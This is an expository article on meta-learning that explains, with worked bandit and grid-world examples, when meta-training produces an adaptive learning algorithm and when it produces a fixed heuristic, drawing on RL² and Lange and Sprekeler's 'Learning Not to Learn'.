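# When meta-learning produces a learning algorithm and when it produces a fixed heuristic

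## What it means to learn to learn, and what else meta-training can produce

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on many related tasks so that it performs well, or learns quickly, on each. Ordinary machine learning fits a model to one task, such as telling cats from dogs, and a new task requires new training. In meta-learning, the designer instead supplies a task distribution (a set of tasks and how often each one occurs) and gives the system only a limited time on each task. Researchers usually hope this will produce a learning procedure that improves at an unfamiliar task as it gains experience of it. It often does, but it can also produce a behaviour that stays the same on every task whatever happens there, or something in between. The result depends largely on how much the tasks differ, how hard they are to learn and how long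 the system has on each.

### Two loops and one objective

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses a robot chef as its running example. The robot goes to homes with different kitchens, and in each one it has to find the pots and spices and remember where they were. This adaptation within a single task is the inner loop, and the time available for it is the lifetime. Before selling the robot, its maker runs it through many training kitchens and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that later visits go better. The weights are the stored numbers that determine how the robot's neural network responds to an input. The slow process of adjusting them across kitchens is the outer loop, or meta-training.

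The outer loop needs a score to improve. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the usual score is the expected total reward over a lifetime, averaged over the task distribution:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t \;\middle|\; \theta, M\right]\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $M$ for a task from the distribution $p(M)$, $T$ for the number of steps in a lifetime and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For prediction tasks, the negative of the loss, a measure of error, replaces the reward. Some designers leave the first few attempts out of the sum. This lets the system practise without poor early results counting against it and, as Beck and colleagues point out, favours riskier exploration.

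The formula counts only reward and has no term for learning. Suppose every kitchen has a gas oven whose loaves always score 1, and a wood oven whose loaves score 2 in one kitchen out of ten and 0 in the others. The robot cannot tell by looking whether a wood oven is good. With no discounting, a robot that never uses the wood oven scores $T$ for a visit of $T$ loaves. A robot that bakes its first loaf in the wood oven, and then stays with whichever oven is better, scores $2T$ in a tenth of the kitchens and $T-1$ in the rest, which averages $1.1T - 0.9$. Trying the wood oven therefore raises the average score only when $T$ is above 9.

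So when each visit lasts five loaves, the best possible robot uses the gas oven in every kitchen, even where the wood oven is twice as good, and further meta-training cannot improve on that strategy. If only one kitchen in a hundred has a good wood oven, the break-even point moves to 99 loaves.

### Learning that happens in the activations

In memory-based meta-learning the weights stay fixed during a task. Whatever the system picks up about the task sits in its activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes as it runs. A recurrent network carries a bundle of these numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads back over the record of the task so far. In a decision task the record holds past actions and rewards; in a classification task it holds past inputs with their correct labels. Improvement of this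 sort, from experience in the input and with unchanged weights, goes by the name of in-context learning. (Other meta-learning methods do change the weights within a task, by a few gradient steps.)

The standard form for reinforcement learning comes from Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, though Beck and colleagues also credit Wang and colleagues. At each step, a recurrent network receives the current state of its environment, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward across all the episodes. The name RL² refers to this use of one reinforcement learner to train another. Duan and colleagues argued that, as long as different tasks require different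 strategies, this setup forces the network to use what it has seen and adapt. The wood oven example shows that this condition is not quite enough, since the kitchens there do differ in which oven is best.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² averaged a total reward of 6.7, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical rule proven optimal for a closely related setting. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. They then trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched the rule's performance. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but the outer loop had not found it.

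A second test used small random environments with ten states and five actions. RL² beat every hand-designed algorithm when it had 10 episodes per environment (156.2 against 150.2 for the best of them) but lost to several when it had 100. Each environment had 140 unknown quantities, far too many to estimate in ten episodes. Duan and colleagues think RL² won at 10 episodes because it stopped exploring sooner than the hand-designed methods did. If they are right, the outer loop had fitted the amount of learning to the number of episodes available.

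### Why the best result is Bayesian, and why that allows both outcomes

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what a system does if it reaches the optimum of a meta-learning objective. Their simplest case is a coin. Meta-training picks a coin with some bias $\theta$ from a distribution $P(\theta)$ and tosses it several times. The network sees the tosses but never the bias, and before each toss it outputs a probability for heads. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual outcome. Averaged over many coins, this loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the real frequencies in the data. After a given history $x_{<t}$, then, the best prediction is the frequency of each outcome $x_t$ among all the coins that could have produced that history:

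$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

The first factor in the sum is the posterior, the probability of each bias given the tosses, as calculated by Bayes' rule. The training data already reflect this weighting, because coins that are more likely to produce a history appear more often among the examples with that history, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network.

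If all biases from 0 to 1 are equally common, the formula reduces to $(n_H + 1)/(n + 2)$ after $n$ tosses with $n_H$ heads, so three heads and a tail give 4/6. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its internal states. The states formed a lattice much like a table of head and tail counts, and the formula uses only those counts.

For tasks with actions, the counterpart is the Bayes-optimal policy, which achieves the highest expected total reward given the true task distribution and the evidence so far. It explores exactly when the expected gain in later reward exceeds the immediate reward given up.

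Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all 20 steps long and simple enough that the optimum could be computed. They trained ten networks per task and found that their predictions, or their rewards in the bandits, were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agent's. They also tested whether each agent's internal states could stand in for the other's. The optimal agent's states reproduced the network's outputs well, but the reverse mapping sometimes failed. They think the likely reason is that the networks keep more information than they need, such as the order of heads and tails when only the counts matter.

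This is good evidence for small problems. Ortega and colleagues themselves call it a very strong assumption that training finds the optimum, and Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. Training had already failed to converge to the optimal policy in the 50-armed bandit experiment of Duan and colleagues.

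A Bayes-optimal predictor need not be adaptive. Suppose three predictors are each trained on a different bag of coins, and each is optimal for its own bag. If every coin in the first bag is fair, its predictor always gives heads a probability of 1/2, whatever the earlier tosses. In the second bag, half the coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is the first kind by four, and each tail divides them by four, so once heads lead by three the odds are 64 to 1 and the predicted probability of heads is about 0.79. If this predictor is given a fair coin, which was not in its training set, its prediction swings towards 0.8 or 0.2 as the lead changes and never settles at 0.5. The third bag contains coins of every possible bias, and only its predictor converges on the bias of whatever coin it gets. When gathering evidence requires some sacrifice,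 as with the wood oven, a short lifetime can make a non-adaptive strategy optimal even when the tasks vary.

### Telling the outcomes apart

The fair-coin predictor and the five-loaf robot are hard-coded heuristics, because meta-training has fixed their behaviour and evidence about the current task does not change it. The predictor for two sorts of coin does task identification. It uses experience to recognise a known task, then applies a stored answer. A system can also memorise its training tasks and answer from the input alone. For example, a robot that recognises a training kitchen by its tiles can go straight to the right drawer. A learned learning algorithm improves with experience even on tasks that were absent from meta-training.

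On the training tasks themselves these can all score equally well, so a high average reward settles little. Three tests do better:

| Outcome | Improvement within a lifetime, on training tasks | Unseen tasks | Altered feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed heuristic | None due to evidence | Same behaviour, good only where it happens to fit | No change |
| Task memorisation | None needed, good from the start | Poor | No change |
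| Task identification | Yes, until the task is clear | Poor unless a known task is close | Switches to another stored answer |
| General learning | Yes | Improves there too | Follows the feedback, including to new answers |

Experimenters usually test performance on unseen tasks by holding some tasks back from meta-training, freezing what the outer loop has learned, and measuring performance after the inner loop has run (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*). Kirsch and colleagues showed that new tasks can be made easily by transforming image datasets. To alter the feedback, an experimenter might swap the payouts of two bandit arms, or relabel all the cats as dogs, and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

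No single column of the table is enough to tell a learning algorithm from a fixed heuristic. A rising reward curve can come from a fixed search route that happens to reach the good places late, so the test also has to change the feedback. Failure on unseen tasks is ambiguous if those tasks are very unlike the training ones. Beck and colleagues note that RL² can generalise badly outside its task distribution, even though it adapts well inside it. A good learner may also ignore a change in payouts one step before its lifetime ends, because it has nothing left to gain by responding.

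The tests also go wrong when lifetime is confused with meta-training length. Lifetime is the time spent on one task, which was ten tosses for Ortega and colleagues' coin predictor. Meta-training length is the number of outer-loop updates, which was 1,000 for the same predictor, each on a batch of 100 sequences. Mikulik and colleagues saw their networks master different parts of an episode at different stages of meta-training, so a network that ignores evidence may only need more updates, although no number of updates would change the five-loaf robot.

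The credit horizon is how far into the future rewards count when the outer loop scores an action, and the discount factor usually sets it. With $\gamma = 0.8$, an endless supply of loaves is worth no more than five loaves now ($1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$), but that value must reach nine for trying the wood oven to break even. A robot trained with that discount will keep using the gas oven even if each visit lasts a thousand loaves, and someone who looked only at the lifetime would misidentify the cause of its rigidity.

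### An older question in biology

Behavioural ecologists were asking when learning is useful before anyone trained such networks. In 1991 David Stephens argued that the answer depends on the pattern of environmental change. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion as being that learning is useful for events that change between generations but are regular within one. Learning is unnecessary if nothing changes between generations, because evolution can build in the right response, and it doesn't help if nothing is regular within a life, because experience then can't predict what comes next. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, observe that this idea is hard to test by comparing living species, because much of their past is unknown. Aimee Dunlap and Stephens therefore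 evolved fruit flies in the laboratory, in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009) and again in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014). According to the review *Origins of Knowledge*, they paired an aversive taste with a colour or an odour for dozens of generations. The later experiment gave the clearest result. It produced lines of flies prepared to learn from different experiences, and supported the hypothesis that the reliability of an association in a population's past shapes what its descendants learn. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, asked the ecologists' question about recurrent networks, with meta-training in place of evolution, and found that meta-training can produce either a learning algorithm or a hard-coded behaviour.

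## A two-armed bandit in which the best strategy is sometimes not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler began with a two-armed bandit simple enough that the best strategy can be worked out analytically. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The noisy arm's mean reward $\mu$ is drawn at the start of each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and stays fixed for that lifetime. Each pull of the noisy arm gives $\mu$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The agent has $T$ pulls per lifetime and tries to maximize its total reward.

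An agent that has not yet tried its noisy arm should expect to lose 1 each time it pulls that arm. But in some lifetimes $\mu$ is above 0, and the noisy arm is the better choice on every pull. The agent can find out only by pulling it, so it has to accept an expected loss to get the information, as in the wood oven example.

The bandit has three adjustable parameters that might determine whether learning is worthwhile: task diversity $\sigma_p$, task complexity $\sigma_l$ and lifetime $T$. If $\sigma_p$ is tiny, the noisy arm is bad in practically every lifetime. $\sigma_l$ represents complexity because noisier rewards take more pulls to average out. Lange and Sprekeler call $\sigma_p$ epistemic uncertainty, which experience can remove, and $\sigma_l$ aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much the agent knows. They treat the noise only as a proxy for complexity, and it is a narrow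 one, since the bandit doesn't require the agent to discover a long sequence of actions.

### What a trial pull is worth

Lange and Sprekeler consider an agent that pulls the noisy arm $n$ times and then spends the remaining $T-n$ pulls on whichever arm looks better. The best $n$ is the one with the highest expected total reward, and if it is 0, the best such strategy is not to learn.

The calculation below, including its numbers, is independent of the paper's. The paper's appendix gives the variance of the agent's estimate of $\mu$ as $1/(1/\sigma_p^2 + n/\sigma_l^2)$, which is the uncertainty about $\mu$ that remains after $n$ pulls and shrinks as $n$ grows. But the value of exploring depends on how widely the estimates spread across different bandits, which grows with $n$. The thresholds below may therefore differ somewhat from those in the paper's published maps.

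Suppose the $n$ trial pulls paid $\bar r$ on average. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior expectation of −1 to give the agent's new estimate, the posterior mean:

$$m = \frac{n\sigma_p^2\,\bar r - \sigma_l^2}{n\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_l^2}$$

With no pulls, $m$ is −1. As pulls accumulate, $m$ moves towards $\bar r$. The evidence and the prior have equal weight when $n = \sigma_l^2/\sigma_p^2$.

Across many bandits $m$ is normally distributed around −1, because an agent cannot expect in advance that its own estimate will rise or fall. The variance of $m$ is the part of the variation in $\mu$ that the trial pulls have uncovered, which is the original variance minus the doubt that remains:

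$$s^2 = \sigma_p^2 - \frac{\sigma_p^2\sigma_l^2}{n\sigma_p^2+\sigma_l^2} = \frac{n\sigma_p^4}{n\sigma_p^2+\sigma_l^2}$$

After the trial the agent chooses the noisy arm if $m$ is above 0 and expects $m$ per pull from it. Otherwise it takes the safe arm and gets 0. The trial itself costs 1 per pull on average, so the expected total is

$$V(n) = -n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,m)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(0,m)] = s\,\varphi(1/s) - \Phi(-1/s)$$

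where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a given point.

When $\sigma_p = \sigma_l = 1$, one trial pull leaves $s^2$ at 1/2 and $m$ halfway between −1 and the payment received. The agent then switches to the noisy arm only if that payment was above 1, which happens in about 8% of bandits. Averaged over all bandits, being able to switch adds 0.025 per remaining pull. In a lifetime of 20 pulls, one trial pull loses 1 on average and gains back 19 × 0.025, or about 0.48, for a net loss of about 0.52. Two trial pulls have a net loss of 1.22, and the best fixed $n$ is 0.

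In a lifetime of 100 pulls, the same single pull returns about 2.49, for a net gain of 1.49. Two pulls raise the value of the option to 0.044 per remaining pull and the net gain to about 2.3. A third pull lowers the net gain to 2.17, so the best $n$ is 2. The shortest lifetime in which exploration produces a net gain is 41 pulls.

The same formula gives the shortest lifetime at which any fixed trial is profitable for other values of diversity and noise:

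| Diversity $\sigma_p$ | Noise $\sigma_l$ | Shortest lifetime at which exploring pays | Trial pulls at that lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | about 1,020 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | about 7,800 | 12 |

Multiplying the noise $\sigma_l$ by five multiplies the necessary lifetime by 25, because the average of 25 pulls at $\sigma_l = 5$ is as informative as one pull at $\sigma_l = 1$. Halving the diversity $\sigma_p$ from 1 to 0.5 has an even larger effect. It raises the necessary lifetime from 41 pulls to thousands, because the noisy arm is then better in only 2.3% of lifetimes, and usually by a small margin.

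The boundary between learning and not learning is a hard threshold, as Lange and Sprekeler say. With $\sigma_p = 1$ and $\sigma_l = 5$, the best number of trial pulls jumps from 0 to 25 when the lifetime increases from 1,019 pulls to 1,020. They describe the threshold in terms of the ratio of $\sigma_l$ to $\sigma_p$, but it also depends on how large both are relative to the average loss of 1 per trial pull. If both standard deviations double from 1 to 2, the ratio is unchanged, but the shortest lifetime at which exploring is worthwhile falls from 41 pulls to 7.

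### How the remaining lifetime limits exploration

The factor $T-n$ in the formula is the number of pulls left when the trial ends. Information about the noisy arm can increase reward only through those pulls. An agent with $\sigma_p = \sigma_l = 1$ that has made 60 of its 100 pulls without trying the noisy arm is in the same position as an agent with a lifetime of 40 pulls. A fixed trial was worth making at the start but no longer is, so a good learner in this bandit explores early or not at all.

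This is part of a more general result about bandits with one known arm. *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (2011) credits Berry and Fristedt (1979) with showing that once the known arm is the best choice, it remains the best choice for every later pull, so the agent only has to decide when to stop pulling the other arm. In this bandit, a pull of the safe arm reveals nothing, so the agent's estimate of the noisy arm doesn't change, while fewer pulls remain in which to use any new information.

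Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, proved a companion result for a family of bandits that includes those with normally distributed payments. If two arms have the same expected payment, the one the agent knows less about is more desirable, because the agent can learn more from trying it. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, a larger $\sigma_p$ means that the agent knows less about the arm, which makes the arm more worth trying even though its expected payment stays at −1.

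A fixed $n$ is not quite the best way to explore, however, because the agent could use the first payments to decide whether to keep exploring. Suppose an agent with $\sigma_p = \sigma_l = 1$ tries the noisy arm once and gives it up for good if the payment is below 0. If the payment is above 0, the agent tries once more, and keeps the noisy arm only if the two payments add up to more than 1. The agent stops after one pull about three times in four, so it gets most of the benefit of two trial pulls while losing not much more than it would with one. This rule is profitable from 27 pulls, compared with 41 for a fixed trial, by the same kind of calculation as before.

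Better stopping rules would lower the threshold further, but only to a limit. If a single pull of the noisy arm revealed $\mu$ exactly, that knowledge would add an average of 0.083 to the reward from each remaining pull, so at least 13 pulls would have to remain to make up for the expected loss of 1 from exploring. In a lifetime of 13 pulls or fewer, no strategy that ever pulls the noisy arm can beat one that always takes the safe arm. A lifetime of 20 lies between this limit and the simple stopping rule's threshold of 27 pulls, so $n = 0$ is certain to be optimal there only for agents that fix their number of trials in advance.

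### What the recurrent networks learned

Lange and Sprekeler tested whether meta-training finds the calculated ideal strategy by training RL² agents on a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$, at several lifetime lengths. Each agent was a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network built to hold information over many steps, with 48 hidden units. It received its previous action and payment and a clock showing how far the lifetime had run, but not $\mu$, $\sigma_p$ or $\sigma_l$. The outer loop ran for 30,000 lifetimes, with a new bandit each time.

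An agent may pull the noisy arm to explore it or because it has already found the arm to be good. To count only exploration, Lange and Sprekeler tested the trained agents on bandits with $\sigma_p$ set to 0. In these bandits $\mu$ is always −1 and the safe arm is always better, so they counted every pull of the noisy arm as exploration. They averaged these counts over five training runs and 100 test lifetimes.

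The resulting maps broadly matched the theory. When diversity was high enough and noise low enough, the agents tried the noisy arm before settling on the safe one; otherwise, they took the safe arm from the start. As predicted, longer lifetimes made learning worthwhile at higher levels of noise. Since the same training procedure and settings produced both behaviours, the difference came from the task distribution and the lifetime.

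This count alone does not show that the exploring agents learn, because an agent that always pulled the noisy arm twice and then went back to the safe arm would get the same score on these test bandits. But Lange and Sprekeler also compared bandits in which the noisy arm was worse with bandits in which it was better. For a lifetime of 100 and a setting where the theory favours learning, the agent explored in both cases and then settled on the better arm. An agent from a setting where the theory favours the safe arm followed a hard-coded heuristic of taking that arm every time, even when the noisy arm was better.

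The agents also differed in their hidden states, which Lange and Sprekeler projected onto a few dimensions and tracked over a lifetime. In the learning agent, the activity moved towards one of two attractors (states in which a network's activity tends to settle), depending on which arm was better. These attractors give the network a way to store which arm is better. In the non-learning agent, the activity appeared to fall into a single attractor whatever the value of $\mu$, with no sign that the network represents which arm is better.

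The theory counts all rewards equally, but Lange and Sprekeler found that starting with a discount factor close to 1 often hindered training. They set it to 0.4 at first and raised it to 0.999 over the first 27,000 lifetimes. At 0.4, all future rewards together count for only two thirds as much as the present one, far too little to justify a trial pull. They also added a bonus for unpredictable choices and gradually reduced it, which they describe as crucial. The bonus probably kept the agents trying both arms until the discount factor was high enough to make exploration worthwhile.

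Snapshots from different points in meta-training fit this account. The agents at first behaved randomly under all conditions, and the two regimes separated only later. Lange and Sprekeler caution that the shrinking bonus may have partly caused this order, so the order is weak evidence about how heuristics and learning algorithms would form under other training methods.

### Why identical training can end in either solution

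Averages over five runs are unreliable near the boundary. If some networks explore for ten pulls and the others never explore, the average is a moderate amount of exploration that no single network shows. Lange and Sprekeler therefore trained 1,000 networks near the boundary and examined them individually. The networks split into non-explorers and learners. As before, the hidden states had one attractor in the non-explorers and two in the learners.

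Lange and Sprekeler explain the split by the meta-learning objective, which can have several local maxima. A local maximum is a solution that scores better than all nearby solutions, though a better one may exist further away. Training by small adjustments moves towards a local maximum that depends on where it starts, and then stays there.

The formula for $V(n)$ shows how this can happen. Suppose $\sigma_p = 1$, $\sigma_l = 5$ and the lifetime is 1,100, slightly longer than the 1,020 at which exploring becomes worthwhile. With no trial pulls, the expected total is 0. With six, it is −4.1, because six noisy rewards provide too little information about $\mu$ to make up for the expected loss from the trial pulls. The total stays negative until the trial reaches 17 pulls and peaks at 2.1 with 28. An agent that makes only a few trial pulls would therefore do better by making fewer, even though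 the best strategy is to make 28.

A network also has to learn both to gather evidence and to act on it, and either skill is of little use without the other. Suppose that, with $\sigma_p = \sigma_l = 1$ and a lifetime of 100, a half-trained network makes two trial pulls, but when the evidence favours the noisy arm, it pulls that arm only some of the time and the safe arm otherwise. Exploring then loses reward unless the network follows the evidence on at least 47% of its remaining pulls. With a lifetime of 50, where the best trial is a single pull, the threshold is 81%. The closer a task is to the boundary, the more reliably a network must already act on evidence for exploring to increase its reward.

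The random seed can affect which solution a network learns, because it sets the initial weights and the particular bandits and payments used in training. If a network happens to respond to payments early on, exploration will increase its reward, and it will get better at both exploring and using the results. Another network may stop exploring before it has learned to use the results. Near the boundary, the two solutions have almost the same value, so a network also gains little reward by switching from one to the other. Image classifiers can split between two solutions in a similar way.

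Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, later found the same trap far from any such boundary. Their bandit has one arm with a guaranteed reward of 0.5, while the other arms average 0 across bandits. Over 100 pulls, it is clearly worth looking for a better arm. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that picks each arm according to how likely it is to be the best, collected a total of 123 on average. Four of five RL² training runs learned to pull only the guaranteed arm, for a total of exactly 50, and the fifth did better but still poorly.

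Norman and Clune describe how this failure develops during training. A randomly initialised agent cannot exploit reliably, so even when it finds the best arm, it does not keep returning to it. Trying the uncertain arms therefore lowers its total reward, and training pushes it to avoid them. The agent then no longer gets the experience from which it could have learned to exploit, and they report that further training does not correct this.

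To check this explanation, they changed the guaranteed payment from 0.5 to 0. Exploring then no longer meant giving up immediate reward, and RL² did well, sampling the arms much as the specialised bandit methods did. This is a good control because the change only lowers the rewards available and does not alter how much memory the task requires. They proposed training one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combining them only after training, so that poor exploitation early in training no longer discourages exploration. This method averaged 128 on the bandit with the guaranteed payment of 0.5.

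An agent that never explores may be optimal or stuck, and its behaviour looks the same in both cases. Lange and Sprekeler could tell the difference over most of their grid because they had a theoretical optimum for comparison. Without one, an experimenter can repeat the training from many seeds, or remove the immediate penalty for exploring, as Norman and Clune did. If exploration then appears, the agent was at least capable of it. This still does not prove that exploring was worthwhile in the original task, because a penalty that affects training may also be large enough that a perfect agent would choose not to explore.

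### How far the result reaches

Like the wood oven, the bandit shows that a fixed behaviour can be best even where adapting would help. With $\sigma_p = 1$, the noisy arm is the better choice in 16% of lifetimes, and in those its reward is 0.53 higher per pull on average. An agent with only ten pulls still does best by always pulling the other arm. Lange and Sprekeler write, in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2022, that hard-coded behaviours should include those "too complex to be learned within a reasonable time frame".

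The ecologists' rule would favour learning here, since $\mu$ changes between lifetimes and is constant within each. Yet even in the table's noiseless case, where one pull reveals $\mu$, that pull isn't worth making in a lifetime of 13. This case also rules out noise, which might count as a kind of irregularity, as the explanation. Whether learning is worthwhile therefore also depends on how much time is left to use what is learned. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in an environment that keeps changing, the relevant time would be how long conditions stay similar rather than the lifetime, though they did not test this.

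The argument depends on the agent having to give up reward to gain information. Ortega and colleagues' coin predictor observed every toss without giving anything up, so an ideal predictor would use the evidence even in a lifetime of two tosses. A short lifetime leaves it less room to improve but can't make ignoring the evidence the better policy. If a predictor responds to varied tasks in a fixed way, there must be some other explanation, such as too little diversity in training or an outer loop that failed to find the optimum.

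Meta-training for a short horizon biases the result towards not learning, or towards heuristics that explore too little to find the best policy. This is a practical problem for systems that must adapt quickly, because a short horizon is the obvious choice for them. Lange and Sprekeler give the example of a robot controller trained in simulation and then moved to a physical machine, where long trial and error could cause damage. Similarly, in the three-armed bandit of *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), exploration faded when each task recurred for fewer episodes.

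It is unclear how much of this applies to larger problems. The bandit has a single unknown number, one alternative with a fixed value, and a lifetime that is the same in training and testing. An agent in a richer task may have many things to learn, some easy and some hard, and the best strategy could be to learn the easy ones and hard-code the rest. The thresholds in the table don't show which things such an agent should learn. Lange and Sprekeler's second experiment, a grid world with rewards at different distances, allows for these intermediate strategies.

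## A grid world in which the length of life decides how far the agent explores

The grid world is a 6×6 maze with three rewards. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and moves one square at a time. The small reward is always in the same square. The medium reward is in one of five squares partway across, and the large reward is in one of the 11 squares along the two far edges, 5 to 10 moves from the start. Lange and Sprekeler drew the positions of the medium and large rewards at random at the beginning of each lifetime and kept them fixed throughout.

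The agent cannot see the rewards. It finds one only by stepping on the right square, which gives it the reward and sends it back to the corner. The reward stays in place, so the agent can return for it as often as time allows. One visit is enough to locate a reward, so the difficulty comes from the number of squares to check and the length of the walk, whereas in the bandit it came from noise.

### Why a search needs repeat trips

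In this example, which uses invented numbers, the small reward is worth 1 and takes 2 moves to reach. The medium reward is worth 3 and takes 8 moves to find, then 4 moves for each later trip. The large reward is worth 9 and takes 20 moves to find, then 8 for each later trip. If too few moves remain for another trip to the larger reward, the agent uses them for the small one.

| Plan | Total in 10 moves | Total in 20 moves | Total in 50 moves |
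|---|---|---|---|
| Only collect the small reward | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Search for the medium reward | 4 | 12 | 34 |
| Search for the large reward | 0 | 9 | 39 |

The 8-move search for the medium reward yields 3, but the agent could have collected 4 from the small reward in that time, so the search loses 1. Each later trip yields 3 in the time the agent could have collected 2 from the small reward, a gain of 1. One repeat trip recovers the loss and a second puts the agent ahead, so the search becomes worthwhile at 16 moves.

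The same reasoning applies to the large reward. In 20 moves, the agent earns 9 by finding it, compared with 12 from the medium plan. Each repeat trip then earns 3 more than the medium plan, so the agent again needs two repeat trips to earn more overall, which takes 36 moves in total. As in the bandit, the agent has to make up the reward it lost by exploring in the time that remains.

### What the agents fixed and what they learned

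Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents with 256 hidden units for a million lifetimes and found three strategies. In their examples, an agent trained on lifetimes of 10 steps walked to the small reward over and over. An agent trained on lifetimes of 20 steps first searched for the medium reward, and one trained on 50 steps searched for the large one. The agents trained on longer lifetimes also avoided stepping on lesser rewards during a search, presumably because that would have sent them back to the corner.

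The 20-step strategy is partly fixed and partly learned. The agent has to find the medium reward in each maze, but it always ignores the large reward, even when that reward is close by. Even the 50-step agent doesn't need to learn the position of the small reward, which never changed during training. Meta-training can store that position in the weights, so the activations only have to represent the uncertain positions.

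It is less clear whether this counts as a learned learning algorithm. One reward had five possible positions and the other had 11, which gives only 55 possible mazes, so an agent met each one about 18,000 times in a million lifetimes. An agent could do well by task identification, recognizing the maze and following a stored route. Distinguishing this from a learning algorithm would require testing the agent with rewards in squares that never held them during training. The experiment does show that the length of the training lifetime determines which differences between mazes the agent responds to.

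The adaptive agents also changed their behaviour within a lifetime. Once an agent had found the large reward, it returned by a shorter route than it had taken while searching. Near the end of its life, when too little time remained for another trip, it switched to the small reward. In the invented example, the 50-move agent has six moves left after its last trip to the large reward, enough to collect the small one three times. The agent can make this switch because its inputs include a clock. Switching is the best use of the remaining steps, though it could look like a failure to use what the agent has learned.

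Lange and Sprekeler see signs that the agents had learned how the maze works. The agents consistently chose the better move when there was one, and chose unpredictably between moves that led to equally short routes. This is fairly weak evidence for an internal map, because the training bonus for unpredictable choices encourages the same pattern in any agent that judges its moves correctly.

They also measured how many dimensions the hidden state used, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

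$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the hidden state along one of its principal components, the independent directions in which it varies. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and $k$ if it is spread evenly over $k$ directions. The ratio rose with the training lifetime, and the first three components accounted for a smaller share of the variation. This may be because an agent that has to remember where rewards are needs a richer state than one that repeats a single walk. But the longer-lived agents also visited more squares over more steps, which could raise the ratio without memory of the rewards.

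### When the test lifetime differs from the training lifetime

An agent trained on only one lifetime length has no reason to learn a strategy that varies with lifetime length. With the invented rewards, an agent that only collects the small reward gets 50 in a lifetime of 100 moves, while searching for the large reward would get it 99. An agent that always starts with a 20-move search gets nothing in a lifetime of ten moves.

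Lange and Sprekeler tested their trained agents on lifetimes both shorter and longer than those used in training. The return per step fell as the difference between training and test lifetimes grew. The best possible return per step also depends on the lifetime (in the invented example it is 0.5 for 10 moves and 0.78 for 50), so agents are better compared on the same test lifetime. When all of them had 100 steps, the shorter an agent's training lifetime was, the worse it did.

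The clock may have added to the difficulty. It normally ran from −1 to 1 over a lifetime. If Lange and Sprekeler rescaled it for a longer test, a reading that used to mean 25 steps were left could now mean 50. They point out that the mismatch is a problem wherever an agent does not know exactly how long it will live.

### Why extra time helped some agents and not others

In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies*, Sohn and colleagues (2020) tested longer lifetimes on tasks with more to learn. Each task consists of subtasks, some of which the agent can do only after completing others. In their Mining environment, an agent needs a stone pickaxe before it can mine iron ore. The agent does not know these dependencies or the reward for each subtask. It gets several practice episodes and then a test episode that determines its score.

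They compared RL² with their own method, MSGI, which works in stages. One policy explores during practice. A hand-designed program then fits decision trees to the record of that practice to infer which subtasks depend on which, and averages the observed rewards. A second policy uses the resulting graph to choose actions in the test.

Sohn and colleagues trained both methods with 10 practice episodes in an environment called Playground and 25 in Mining, then tested them with up to 20 and 50. MSGI kept improving beyond the number of episodes used in training. RL² barely improved on the larger Playground tasks, and its performance fell at the highest episode counts on two of the three sets of these tasks and in Mining. A reinforcement learning agent that started from scratch on every task eventually overtook RL².

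The longer budget only partly explains why RL² stalled, because many of the test tasks were also larger. The Playground training tasks had 13 subtasks, while those on which RL² stalled had 15 or 16. The agents also received the number of remaining practice episodes as an input, so a budget of 20 produced values that never occurred in training, where the budget was 10.

A version of MSGI that explored at random also kept improving with more practice, so MSGI's advantage over RL² cannot depend on a learned exploration strategy. The program that infers the graph can use an eleventh episode in the same way as the first ten, whereas RL² learned how to use evidence in training that always stopped at ten. MSGI also started with an advantage because its designers built in the knowledge that every task is a graph of dependencies.

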